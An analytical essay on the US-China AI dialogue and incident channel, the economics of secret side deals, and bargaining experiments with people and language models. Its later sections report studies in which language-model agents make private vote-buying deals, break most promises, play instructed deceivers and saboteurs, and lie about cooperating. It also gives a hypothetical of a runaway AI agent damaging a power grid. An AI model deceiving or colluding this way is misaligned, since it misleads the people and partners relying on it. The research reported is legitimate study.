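The channel lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the channel's reliance on diplomats and White House officials rather than on institutions with technical knowledge and authority over advanced models. That may have made it easier to abandon, but a new administration that saw AI mostly as a race with China could also have closed a channel staffed by engineers.

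The talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing on May 13–15, 2026. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article by aisafetychina, calls this the end of a two-year freeze. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and that talks could begin within four to eight weeks. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington had suggested a broader aim, urging both countries to "check brakes before setting off".

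The first session took place in September, about four months after the summit. It was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the trade talks for the United States, so the Treasury, which has traditionally had little to do with AI, gained a central role in AI diplomacy. Asia Society warns that Bessent's small staff will struggle to coordinate the many other agencies that want to be involved.

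Putting AI under the trade talks could help the two sides reach a package deal, since the same negotiators handle tariffs. The public record contains no such deal. On November 16, three days before the presidents met again, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect what the presidents had agreed about military uses, AsiaOne reported.

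### Two accounts of each meeting

Neither government publishes minutes, so outsiders have to compare what each chooses to announce.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Beijing summit, May 2026** | The official fact sheet does not mention AI. Bessent counts talks on "AI protocols" among the three main achievements | The presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments |
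| **Trade consultations, September** | Bessent focused on creating an incident channel | The two sides held their first AI dialogue under these consultations |
| **Washington summit, September** | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for incidents | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for incidents |
| **Shenzhen, November 19** | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | The two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control |

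In May, the two governments differed over whether to announce the dialogue at all. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit covers aircraft, beef, soybeans and critical minerals, and its title highlights benefits for American workers, farmers and industry. Two days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced the AI dialogue at a press briefing, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China presented itself as one of two leading powers with a shared duty to govern AI. The American government had less reason to publicize talks with a rival to its domestic audience.

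Asia Society reads the lack of an American announcement as an early sign that Washington was less ready for the talks. Alternatively, the administration may have wanted the talks without publicly committing to them. Bessent's interviews made that possible, because a government can abandon a remark more easily than an item in a published list of results.

Both sides released very little information about the September consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". China's Commerce Ministry used the same words three days later to describe the whole round of trade talks. Information about the American focus on the incident channel comes from Berkowitz rather than from an official account of the session.

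The two governments came closest to a common text after the Washington summit. Both versions, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) on ChinaTechNews.com, describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government continued to write "AI". The difference may matter little in practice, but it shows that one government can announce a shared commitment that the other does not visibly keep.

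Matching accounts from both governments are better evidence than an account from one, because the governments want to impress different audiences and an invented agreement would have to suit both. By this standard, outsiders can be fairly confident that the dialogue and the channel formally exist, but less confident about the agreement on military decisions.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the presidents met in Shenzhen for about an hour during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. On television the next day, Bessent called the military agreement a major achievement of the trip. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) presents human control of AI as something Xi called for and does not mention military decisions. The two accounts are compatible, since human control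 of AI would include control in war, but only the American account describes a commitment by both sides about the use of force.

Even Bessent's version leaves the scope unclear. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target in a border skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Publishing the exact wording would remove the doubt, if the presidents agreed on any. Without agreed wording, each government can later say it is keeping the agreement as it understood it.

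Neither Xinhua's account nor the AsiaOne report mentions a separate session of the dialogue in Shenzhen, although both governments had said an exchange would take place by or in November. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What the incident channel requires

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the two governments had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. Some people compare the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

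According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent wants each government to be able to warn the other quickly if one of its own models is involved in a serious incident. Neither government has published a requirement to use the warning channel, and the two have not announced which officials will run it or how the recipient of a warning must respond. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant a warning or what each side would tell the other.

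These gaps would matter in an emergency. Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent, which then damages a Chinese power grid. Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua University scholar whose views aisafetychina summarizes, warns that one country could mistake such a malfunction for a deliberate attack. An American official could use the channel to say it was an accident. But a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same thing, so by the logic of Farrell and Gibbons the message alone should not reassure anyone.

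A warning about the runaway agent would be more convincing if the United States sent it before China noticed any damage, because an attacker would not want to give China time to defend itself. The United States could also send technical evidence, such as the agent's logs. A threshold that required warnings only after confirmed damage would lose much of the benefit of warning early.

Confidentiality could make such warnings more likely, because a government may be willing to admit an accident to its rival but not to voters and investors. This is the subversion case, except that the home audience is the one that would prevent honesty. However, other countries at risk from the same agent might not hear about the accident.

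The staff would also need to understand the warnings they received. Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority in both governments. The main American center for testing advanced models, part of the Commerce Department, cannot order a company to do anything. Security agencies have more power but less experience with the models. China also lacks a body with clear authority to assess the risks of its most advanced systems. If only diplomats staffed the channel, they might lose hours finding someone who could judge a warning.

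The two governments could settle some of this without revealing secrets by running practice alerts and agreeing on a list of examples that would call for a warning. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency arises. Using the channel regularly would also show each side how quickly the other answers. Years of silence would be hard to interpret, because there might have been no incidents or neither government might have wanted to admit one.

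### A foundation for others or a closed club

Some Chinese experts think that China and the United States have to agree before anyone else can. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, argues that only these two countries have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world towards an effective framework. Any serious limit on computing power would also need both countries, since they hold most of it.

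Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua University, has suggested that the two countries build on their Lima statement about nuclear weapons by agreeing on more detailed ways to assess and control the risks. They would also extend the understanding to other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, and bring it to the UN. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom likewise argue for starting with few members, but Sun's proposal starts with a principle rather than a demanding rule.

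Cai Cuihong of Fudan University objects to a closed club of technological powers and says that AI governance must include developing countries. In the same article, Cai says China would not accept a passive role under rules for assessing AI risk that the United States had defined alone. Other countries could say the same about rules that the United States and China had defined together. Like Romer and Rosenthal's voters, they would only be able to accept or reject someone else's proposal, and the two powers could settle their differences at the others' expense.

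The two governments describe the purpose differently. According to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October that they should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at the Shenzhen summit Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. Wang's statement does not commit China to anything, and China may enjoy sounding more cooperative than its rival. But Trump's statement makes it hard to argue that Washington is working toward a worldwide agreement.

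So far the talks have given other countries little they can use, because the governments have published no definitions or procedures that others could adopt. The talks have not clearly done much harm to multilateral cooperation either, since without them the United States would probably still oppose a binding treaty, and the UN dialogue would still exclude military AI.

The Shenzhen agreement may have been a missed opportunity. The presidents met in the same week that delegates in Geneva were arguing over whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. If the presidents had agreed in private on a joint text saying that no major military operation should begin without a human decision, the treaty's supporters could have asked both governments to accept the same sentence in Geneva, although it would not have given them the binding rules they wanted.

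## Secret side deals and the parties left out

Two states can use a confidential channel to agree on a common position, or to excuse each other from promises they have made to everyone else. Such a side deal may benefit both of them while leaving the group as a whole worse off, and the possibility of one can stop other governments from signing the wider agreement.

### When a hidden exemption pays

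Suppose A, B and C agree to limit the computing power they use to train AI models. The agreement is worth 1 to each of them compared with no agreement. A and B then secretly let each other exempt one military data center. A and B each gain 1 from this, and C loses 3.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All three keep the limit** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **A and B have a side deal, and C does not know** | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
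| **C finds out and withdraws its own restraint** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If C knew about the side deal, it would withdraw, because 0 is better than −2. A and B would then each lose 2 and be worse off than if they had kept the limit. If q is the chance that C finds out at once, A and B can each expect 2(1 − q) from the side deal. This is more than the 1 they get by complying only if q is below one half.

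C may also find out late. Suppose the payoffs repeat every year and C discovers the deal after k years. Compared with complying, A gains 1 in each of the first k years and loses 1 in every later year, for a total of

(1 − 2δᵏ) / (1 − δ).

This is positive only if δᵏ is below 0.5. If A's discount factor δ is 0.6, A gains from the deal if it stays hidden for at least two years. If δ is 0.9, it has to stay hidden for at least seven. C can therefore deter patient partners even if it is slow to detect a breach, as long as its withdrawal would still hurt them when it does. Withdrawal might not hurt A and B if the exempt data centers had already given them a decisive lead.

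A and B would probably not get their exemption if they asked for it openly. Together they gain 2 and C loses 3, so C could pay them to drop the exemption and still come out ahead. Secrecy lets A and B ignore C's loss, which economists call an externality, an effect on someone outside the deal.

### A supplier and two competing buyers

Economists first worked out the theory of such deals for companies. *Opportunism in Multilateral Vertical Contracting* (McAfee and Schwartz, 1994) studies a supplier that sells to several competing firms under separate contracts. Each firm fears that the supplier and a rival will renegotiate their contract to benefit themselves at the firm's expense. McAfee and Schwartz call this opportunism. The supplier would do better if it could publicly commit to all its contracts at the outset.

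An example in Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) shows why. Its numbers are scaled up here to make it easier to follow. One supplier sells to firms 1 and 2, and none of the three has production costs. The firms resell every unit at a price of $24 minus $1 for each unit on the market.

| | Firm 1 buys | Firm 2 buys | Price | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best joint result** | 6 | 6 | $12 | $144 |
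| **Secret extra sale to firm 2** | 6 | 9 | $9 | $135 |
| **Both firms expect secret sales** | 8 | 8 | $8 | $128 |

In the best joint result, the supplier charges each firm $72 for six units, which is all the firm can earn from them. But once firm 1 has signed, the supplier can secretly sell firm 2 nine units instead of six. Firm 2 then earns $81, so the supplier can charge it $9 more. Firm 1 earns only $54 from its six units and loses $18.

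Firm 1 can anticipate this and will refuse to pay $72. Each firm ends up buying eight units, the quantity at which the supplier can gain nothing from another secret sale. Each pays $64, so the supplier collects $128 instead of $144. It loses $16 because the firms don't trust it, even if it never intended to cheat them.

A government that supplied chips to two rival states would have the same problem. Each buyer would offer more, in money or in concessions, for a promise that the other's supply would stay small. But a buyer that could not see the other's contract would have no reason to believe the promise.

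Segal's general model covers any number of parties and allows private deals to help outsiders as well as hurt them. Under fairly broad conditions, parties that contract privately do too much that hurts others and too little that helps them. By this logic, A and B would grant each other too many exemptions and share too little safety research, because neither counts what C would gain from safer models. Private contracting does no harm if the best joint result leaves each party unaffected by what the others agree. For example, a secret agreement between A and B to warn each other about accidents would do C little harm.

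### Guessing at the terms of an unseen deal

A firm that receives an unexpected offer has to guess what its rival was offered. *Vertical Contract Disclosure in Three Tier Industries* (2023) describes three kinds of belief economists usually consider.

With passive beliefs, the firm assumes its rival still has the contract everyone expected. If the supplier offers firm 2 nine units, firm 2 assumes firm 1 has six and pays $81, which makes the secret sale profitable. With symmetric beliefs, the firm assumes its rival has received the same offer. Firm 2 then expects 18 units on the market at a price of $6 and pays no more than $54. The supplier would collect $126 in total instead of $144, so it does not make the secret offer.

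A firm with wary beliefs assumes that the supplier has made the rival whichever offer best serves the supplier, given the offer the firm itself received. Rey and Vergé (2004), in *Bilateral Control with Vertical Contracts*, consider wary beliefs more plausible than passive beliefs in many situations, and find that the supplier still behaves opportunistically in a broad range of them.

When all the parties work from one published text, a government can reasonably hold symmetric beliefs, meaning it assumes the others have been offered the same terms. If A negotiates with each party separately, C has to be wary. An unusually generous offer from A might mean that A badly wants an agreement, or that it has already arranged with B not to honor the offer.

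In the opening example, suppose C thinks there is a chance s that A and B have a side deal it would never discover. Signing is then worth

(1 − s) × 1 − s × 2 = 1 − 3s

to C, which refuses if s is above one third. A and B may have no side deal and may sincerely want the agreement, but they have no document that proves the absence of another document. Denying it in public would be cheap talk. If C also realizes that A and B would profit from a hidden exemption and could easily keep one hidden, it should put s close to 1. All three then lose an agreement that each of them wanted.

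Governments that might cheat therefore have a reason to accept rules that would expose them. The same is true of the United States and China, whose differing accounts of their AI talks leave other states unsure what was said.

According to McAfee and Schwartz, suppliers may reassure firms with crude commitments, such as dealing with only one firm. They think this could also explain why franchise contracts are so uniform and change so little over time. A treaty that allows no individual exceptions gives similar reassurance but fits each country less well.

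Publishing every contract does not always help the weaker parties. In one of Segal's applications, an established seller pays buyers to promise not to buy from a newcomer. Each signature makes the newcomer less likely to enter the market, which hurts the buyers who have not signed. If the offers are public, those buyers can see that holding out has become less attractive, so the seller can pay them less to sign. Private offers remove this advantage, which gives the seller less reason to sign up so many buyers. A state that gave others access to its chips on condition that they avoid a rival's could use publicity the same way.

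### Private settlements at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a most-favored-nation rule against discriminatory side deals. A member that lowers a trade barrier for one member must lower it for all. But when one member files a complaint about another's barriers, the two must first hold private consultations, and other members rarely learn the exact terms of a settlement.

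Both sides have a reason to discriminate. The complaining country wants the newly opened market to itself, and the defendant wants to let in as few imports as possible. In earlier talks over beef, Japan created a category that only the United States exported and lowered barriers for that category but not for other beef.

Kucik and Pelc (2015), in *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, looked for signs of such deals in 242 disputes filed from 1995 onward. They measured the defendant's imports of the disputed products from every trading partner over the five years after each dispute ended. They compared imports from the complainant with imports from other members, allowing for earlier trade and the size of each economy. If settlements followed the rule, the complainant should have had no advantage.

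| How the dispute ended | Complainant's advantage over other members | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| **Private settlement** | 55% | Yes |
| **Public ruling** | 4% | No |
| **All disputes** | 21% | No |

The model predicts that annual imports after a private settlement will be about $750,000 from a complainant and $484,000 from another member. The first row of the table comes from these two figures. The article puts the advantage at 68%, which doesn't match these figures.

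Complainants may have had more at stake, since countries tend to complain about the barriers that hurt them most. Kucik and Pelc reply that higher stakes should also have given complainants an advantage after public rulings. They also found that anti-dumping cases, which often concern duties aimed at one country's exports, went to a ruling more often than they settled.

The reply is reasonable but not decisive. Judging by the standard errors, a difference this large between settlements and rulings would arise by chance about one time in ten if privacy had no effect. The disputes that countries settle may also differ from the ones they litigate in ways the data do not capture. The study measures how outsiders did compared with the complainant, so it does not show that outsiders lost trade they had before. Parsons and colleagues (2022) reran the analysis with Kucik and Pelc's own data and code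 and reproduced most of the seven claims they checked, which makes calculation errors less likely but does not show what caused the pattern.

Other members can sometimes join the consultations as third parties. Earlier research found that this makes settlement much less likely, and that as few as five third parties make it nearly impossible. Kucik and Pelc confirm that settlements become rarer, but find that those that are reached are better for everyone else. When one third party joins, average annual imports from countries with no part in the dispute rise from $1.9 million to over $3.5 million. But important disputes may attract more third parties, and Kucik and Pelc did not model who chooses to join.

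The third parties may have been trying to protect only themselves. A Japanese trade official told Kucik and Pelc that Japan joins disputes partly to make sure that neither side does the other a favor that excludes Japan. Two governments negotiating over AI might treat absent countries better if even one other government were present, whatever its motives. They would also find it harder to agree, for the same reasons that favor closed talks.

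### Bilateral bargaining when everyone gets the same terms

The WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), is a more encouraging case. In its first five negotiating rounds, between 1947 and 1961, governments bargained in pairs, one product at a time, under the most-favored-nation rule. *Gradualism in the GATT* (2019) argues that these conditions gave them a strong motive to bargain strategically. A country could, for example, offer little and wait to benefit from tariff cuts that others had obtained by making concessions.

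Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu (2015), in *Multilateral Trade Bargaining*, examined this with declassified records of the offers governments made each other on individual products. They later concentrated on the 1950–51 round in Torquay, England. Their online data appendix (2019) explains how to recover that round's complete history of offers and counteroffers. The final version of *Multilateral Trade Bargaining* reports a lack of strategic behavior, and finds that what happened in talks between two governments was partly a response to the wider negotiation.

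It attributes this to two features of the GATT. One is the most-favored-nation rule, which prevented a country from undercutting a concession to one partner by secretly giving another a lower tariff. The other is multilateral reciprocity, under which each country balanced what it gave and got across all its partners instead of with each one separately. For example, A might give B concessions worth 10 and get 6 from B and 4 from C. If every pair had to balance, A would cut its offer to B to 6. With multilateral reciprocity, A can leave the offer at 10.

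In *Multilateral Trade Bargaining and Dominant Strategies*, Bagwell and Staiger use a three-country model to show that these two rules can give each country a proposal that is best for it whatever the others propose. A country in that position does not need to guess what its partners are offering each other.

Torquay has no comparison group, so the records cannot show how the same governments would have behaved without the rules. Delegates may also have made threats that nobody wrote down. Even with the rules, the talks between the United States and the United Kingdom at Torquay failed, according to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. The summary also mentions the principal supplier rule, under which a government negotiates a tariff mainly with the country that exports most of the product. That country gets most of the benefit, so others have less to gain by waiting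 for free concessions.

### Extending the same terms to everyone

AI negotiators could copy the most-favored-nation rule, but it would work differently for a limit than for a tariff. Extending a tariff cut to everyone makes trade freer, which is the purpose of the agreement. If A and B had to extend their exemption to C, the limit on computing power would be gone and all three would get 0. The rule could still deter A and B from agreeing to an exemption, because each would rather keep the limit and get 1, but only if C could find out about the exemption and claim it.

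A party that discovers a side deal may gain nothing from a right to the same terms. McAfee and Schwartz show that nondiscrimination clauses generally cannot prevent opportunism, and the supplier example illustrates one reason. If firm 1 had the right to firm 2's terms, it could buy nine units for $81. The price would then fall to $6, and firm 1 would lose $27 instead of $18. Segal (2003) adds in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* that the effects of requiring the same terms for all parties depend on whether each party becomes more or less eager to sign as others do.

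Equal terms would work much the same way for benefits such as chips or access to models as they do for tariffs, but governments restrict these benefits partly for security reasons and would not want to extend them to rivals. The Council of Europe's AI treaty contains no most-favored-nation rule, and the AI summit declarations are voluntary and so create no binding concessions to extend. The GATT's most-favored-nation rule covers chips as traded goods, but governments can invoke the agreement's security exception for export controls.

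### Depositing and disclosing the text

Governments could also deposit the text of every bilateral agreement with a secretariat. Treaty law already requires something similar. Under the UN Charter, members must register their treaties with the UN, which publishes them. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, parties that change a treaty among themselves normally have to notify the others, and may not weaken the others' rights under it. These rules would apply to a binding AI treaty but not to an informal understanding, which is probably the form a side deal between two AI powers would take.

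The WTO's experience suggests that a duty to notify is weak if governments can decide how much to write. Kucik and Pelc collected 91 settlement notices, which averaged nine pages if they came before a public ruling and 28 pages if they came after one. Hungary and Croatia reported theirs in a single sentence, and some governments never reported their settlements.

A secretariat would be more useful if it could demand the full text of a side deal and check it against the wider agreement, while keeping the sensitive parts confidential. Kucik and Pelc suggest that the WTO's director-general could review and approve private settlements this way. They compare this to the Tunney Act, a US law that requires a judge to confirm that the government's antitrust settlements with companies are in the public interest. No official at the AI summits or the UN's Global Dialogue has this power, and the United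 States and China would be unlikely to grant it over their own talks.

A simpler rule would let two governments negotiate in private but make them publish the result soon after signing. WTO members have discussed requiring governments to disclose the detailed terms of each settlement within ten days, after which any member could raise objections. Negotiators could still make concessions privately, and outsiders could object before the deal had been in force for long. The nearest equivalents in AI are the declarations on private companies that governments make under the Council of Europe's treaty and the statements that the United States and China issue after their meetings. The declarations cover only each government's own choices, and the statements do not include the text of any agreement.

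A disclosure rule cannot force A and B to publish an arrangement they never wrote down, but it would make hiding the arrangement a breach in itself. If the exemption leaked, C would then not have to prove harm.

Secret side deals are much more likely to be discovered in trade than in AI. Exporters notice when a rival gets better terms, and customs offices publish figures on what crosses the border. Even so, Japanese trade officials told Kucik and Pelc that some discriminatory deals are nearly impossible to detect, and the two could find the pattern only by averaging over many disputes. Governments publish no comparable figures on who trains which models with how much computing power. If A and B exempted a data center, C might suspect nothing until one of them released a model better than the limit should have allowed. A government can also raise a tariff again after others object, but A and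 B could keep the model.

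## Experiments on private messages, with people and with language models

Diplomatic records rarely show what two parties told each other in private. In a laboratory, researchers can read every message and compare it with what the sender did next.

### When three of five votes are enough

Agranov and Tergiman (2014), in *Communication in multilateral bargaining*, had 235 students in Los Angeles divide money in groups of five. In each game, a computer picked one member at random to propose a split of 250 tokens, worth $5. The proposal passed if three of the five voted for it. Otherwise, the total shrank by 20% and the computer again picked a proposer at random. Some students could not communicate, while others could chat before the proposal, either with the whole group or with members they chose.

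After a rejection, 200 tokens remain and all five players have the same prospects, so each can expect 40 by voting no. In theory, then, a proposer offers 40 to each of two members, gives the other two nothing and keeps 170. Chat should not change this, because messages are non-binding and don't directly affect payoffs.

In practice, chat helped proposers. In the last five games, they kept an average of 144 tokens with chat and 110 without it. The two least favored members usually got almost nothing in both versions. Groups rejected their first proposal about as often with chat (15% of the time) as without it (13%).

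Proposers gained because voters told them how many tokens they wanted for their votes. At least one voter did this in 93% of the later conversations, and nearly all of these messages were private. One voter offered an "auto yes" for 40. A voter who asked for 50 could lose their place to someone who asked for less, without seeing the other offer. Practice alone did not have this effect. In a group of 30 students who played 30 games without chat, proposers still kept only about 105 tokens in the second half.

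Agranov and Tergiman describe a later experiment with similar results, in which groups of three divided $30. Proposers kept an average of $14.60 without communication and between $17.60 and $19 with it.

### When everyone must agree

Agranov and Tergiman (2018), in *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, ran the same game with 155 students but required all five votes. Under this rule, chat had the opposite effect on the proposer's share. The table gives results for the last five games, and the shares are from proposals that passed immediately.

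| | Majority, no chat | Majority, chat | Unanimity, no chat | Unanimity, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer's average share** | 110 | 144 | 64 | 50 |
| **Groups that rejected the first proposal** | 13% | 15% | 44% | 7% |
| **Main channel for bargaining** | None | Private | None | Public |

When decisions had to be unanimous, groups that could chat kept 99% of the original money, while groups that couldn't lost about 15% to delays. Nearly all the groups with chat split the tokens equally. Four in five of their later conversations included an appeal to fairness, and about 90% of the voters who discussed the game did so only in public.

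The voting rule matters because it determines whether a proposer can replace one voter with another. Under majority rule, the proposer needs only two of the four voters, so each has a reason to undercut the others in private. Under unanimity, the proposer needs all four, so a voter gains nothing by quietly asking for less, but voters can publicly call for 50 tokens each to show the proposer what everyone will accept. Without chat, proposers had to guess how much inequality the others would tolerate and often guessed wrong. Rejected proposals gave the proposer 74 tokens on average.

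The benefit took time to appear. In the first game, few groups rejected the opening proposal, whether or not they could chat. Later, some proposers in the chat version made an offer before anyone had written a message, and over 80% of those offers were equal splits too. The students had probably learned from earlier games what would pass. Governments that negotiate a new kind of agreement only once may not have that experience.

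AI forums that decide by consensus resemble the unanimity game, in which freer communication made agreement much easier. A club whose leader can choose its members is closer to the majority game. If several governments want the same place in a chip supply group, each might offer more in private than it would if it could see the others' offers.

### Choosing who can read a message

The students in both experiments chose their own channels, so the results do not show that private messages caused the unequal splits. In *Durable Coalitions and Communication*, Baron, Bowen and Nunnari instead assigned each committee no communication, only public messages or only private ones. The committees made a series of decisions, and each decision became the fallback for the next. Public messages led to more coalitions that included everyone, while private messages led to more coalitions that served a bare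 majority. This is better evidence that privacy itself helps some members leave others out, at least where a majority can decide.

Bolton, Chatterjee and McGinn (2003) also studied how communication affects three-person bargaining. According to Agranov and Tergiman, who describe this experiment together with a similar one from 2008, participants chose among preset divisions of money, and the total depended on who joined the coalition. The form of communication, such as face to face, by computer or in private rooms, affected the size of the coalition. Nobody was the proposer, so these experiments don't test whether private talk strengthens an agenda setter.

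### Private deals between language models

Researchers now run similar games with language models as players. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) put five copies of the same model in a group and gave each copy 20 tokens per round. Each copy decided how many to put in a common pool, which the software multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. A player got back 0.32 tokens for each token it contributed, so it earned most by giving nothing, but all five earned more if everyone gave than if no one did. One experiment varied only the model and the available channels.

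| Average contribution out of 20 | No messages | Public only | Private only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 10.0 | 20.0 | 16.6 | 19.9 |
| **GPT-4o** | 10.0 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| **DeepSeek V3** | 9.7 | 15.1 | 13.5 | 15.1 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 5.6 | 15.0 | 3.3 | 18.5 |
| **Grok 3** | 0.4 | 19.0 | 12.2 | 19.0 |
| **Qwen Plus** | 0.0 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| **Average** | 5.9 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 14.7 |

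Public messages raised contributions much more than private ones did, but groups with both channels contributed as much as groups with only public messages.

Seyedin and colleagues attribute the weaker effect of private messages to side deals and promises that nobody could enforce. A simpler possible explanation is that private messages were just a slow way to coordinate a group, since each reached only one of the other four players, while a public message reached all of them.

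Gemini's average contribution in the game without messages also differed between two separate experiments, at 12.0 tokens in one and 5.6 in the other. That gap is much larger than Gemini's drop from 5.6 to 3.3 when it could send only private messages, so the apparent finding that private messages can lead to lower contributions than no messages may be noise.

In other versions of the game, the players elected a manager every five rounds, who could reward and punish the others. Candidates could privately promise rewards for votes. Only Claude and Qwen offered such deals when the job paid nothing extra. When it came with a salary of five tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok also offered them, and Qwen's rate rose from 12 to 26 per 100 turns. GPT-4o offered none in either case. Positions that control a negotiation, such as the chair, may also attract more private deals when they are worth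 more to the holder.

Both sides kept their word in only 18% of the deals that the researchers could follow from offer to outcome. The voter broke the deal in 39% of cases and the manager in 33%. A manager who has already won has little reason to pay for the votes, because the payment comes out of its own tokens. The secret exemption that A and B granted each other in the previous section is more likely to hold, because neither has to pay the other afterwards.

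Secrecy about punishment had a smaller effect. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke none of their public promises about contributions when the manager punished players openly, and between 2% and 4.3% when the manager punished anonymously. Qwen broke about 21% either way. With so few repetitions, differences of two or three points are weak evidence of an effect.

### When a partner can answer a lie

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had small models play ten rounds of four two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In half of the 19,200 pairings, each player sent one sentence before every move. The instructions presented the game in one of six settings, such as business or international relations.

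The players changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. With messages, they also cooperated more and earned more on average. In the international relations setting, messages made play steadier in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and game and had no clear effect in the other three.

A more predictable partner is valuable in diplomacy, but much of the gain in predictability came from an odd habit of the models. When it could not send messages, Qwen 2.5 nearly always switched moves every round, even in a game where one move was always best. Lorè and colleagues replayed its decisions with unrelated text in place of the partner's message and still got more than half of the immediate effect, so some of the steadiness came from having extra text to read rather than from what the partner said.

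In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) looked more closely at honesty. They instructed each copy of one model, Gemma 3 12B, to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive. Pairs of copies then played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the first section. The software reversed one move in ten, so a player could not tell a deliberate defection from an accidental one.

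Messages helped honest players recover from these accidents. After both players had defected, neutral players returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without. Deceptive players broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, but their partners could respond by defecting, so lying did not benefit them for long. In a simulation where more successful types spread through a population, messages caused the deceptive type to die out.

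Messages had a very different effect in a game where four players shared a resource that pollution slowly ruined. In each round, a player could harvest for itself or clean for everyone. One deceptive player among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while the other three players' earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38 each. In 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceptive player had said it would clean.

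The others could see from the record of moves that it was harvesting. They kept cleaning because they could not exclude it, and the resource would have collapsed for everyone if they had stopped. Punishing a single party that broke a limit on computing power could be hard for the same reason.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues partly blame the public channel, where no single player has to challenge a liar. But the games also differ in the number of players and in whether a player can punish one partner without punishing the others. The two-player game also cannot show the effect of privacy, because it has no third player to keep a message from.

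### Knowing who wants the talks to fail

Some governments may join AI negotiations to obstruct them. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested whether language models could cope with such a party. Five players negotiated over five issues with four options each, giving 1,024 possible deals. Four of the five had to accept a deal for it to pass, and one player secretly wanted no agreement. All messages were public, but each player's preferences were private. After every game, the players rated how much they trusted each other and carried the ratings into the next game.

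By the fifth game in the main version, players rated the saboteur below everyone else in at least 82% of assessments. Yet players who had the ratings but no advice on how to use them did not reach agreement significantly more often than players without ratings. About half or more of the games ended without a deal, although every game had a possible deal that all four honest players could have accepted.

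Once the saboteur votes no, the other four must all vote yes for a proposal to pass. Honest players accepted each other's proposals in at most about 60% of votes, even when the offer met their minimum. If three voters each accept 60% of the time and decide independently, a proposal passes 22% of the time (0.6³). Some players also voted against deals they could have accepted because they assumed those deals would fail anyway because of the saboteur's vote.

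Advice on how to use the ratings helped Grok 4.1 Fast much more than Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the version with fewer hard bargainers, agreement among copies of Grok rose from 45.5% without ratings to 68.5% with both ratings and advice. Gemini gained at most 16 points. The advice did not reliably help when the ratings carried no information, so the players needed both advice and informative ratings.

The study suggests that a government may correctly identify an obstructive party and still fail to build an agreement that bypasses it. A consensus rule would make success even less likely.

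Agreement can also be a poor measure of success. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries that bargain in pairs over tariffs and market shares. If a country promises one supplier 30% of its market, the others share the remaining 70%, so each deal affects countries outside it. Players with a simple prompt reached agreement 75% of the time but scored 57.1 on the simulation's index of economic health. Players that revised their strategy after seeing how earlier deals worked out scored 68.8.

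### Promises in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven powers negotiate, then submit their moves at the same time. Nothing enforces their promises. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built a system that lets ordinary language models play the full game, with private and public messages. They studied four models, each playing France in eight games, and used GPT-4o to identify each model's promises and check them against its next moves.

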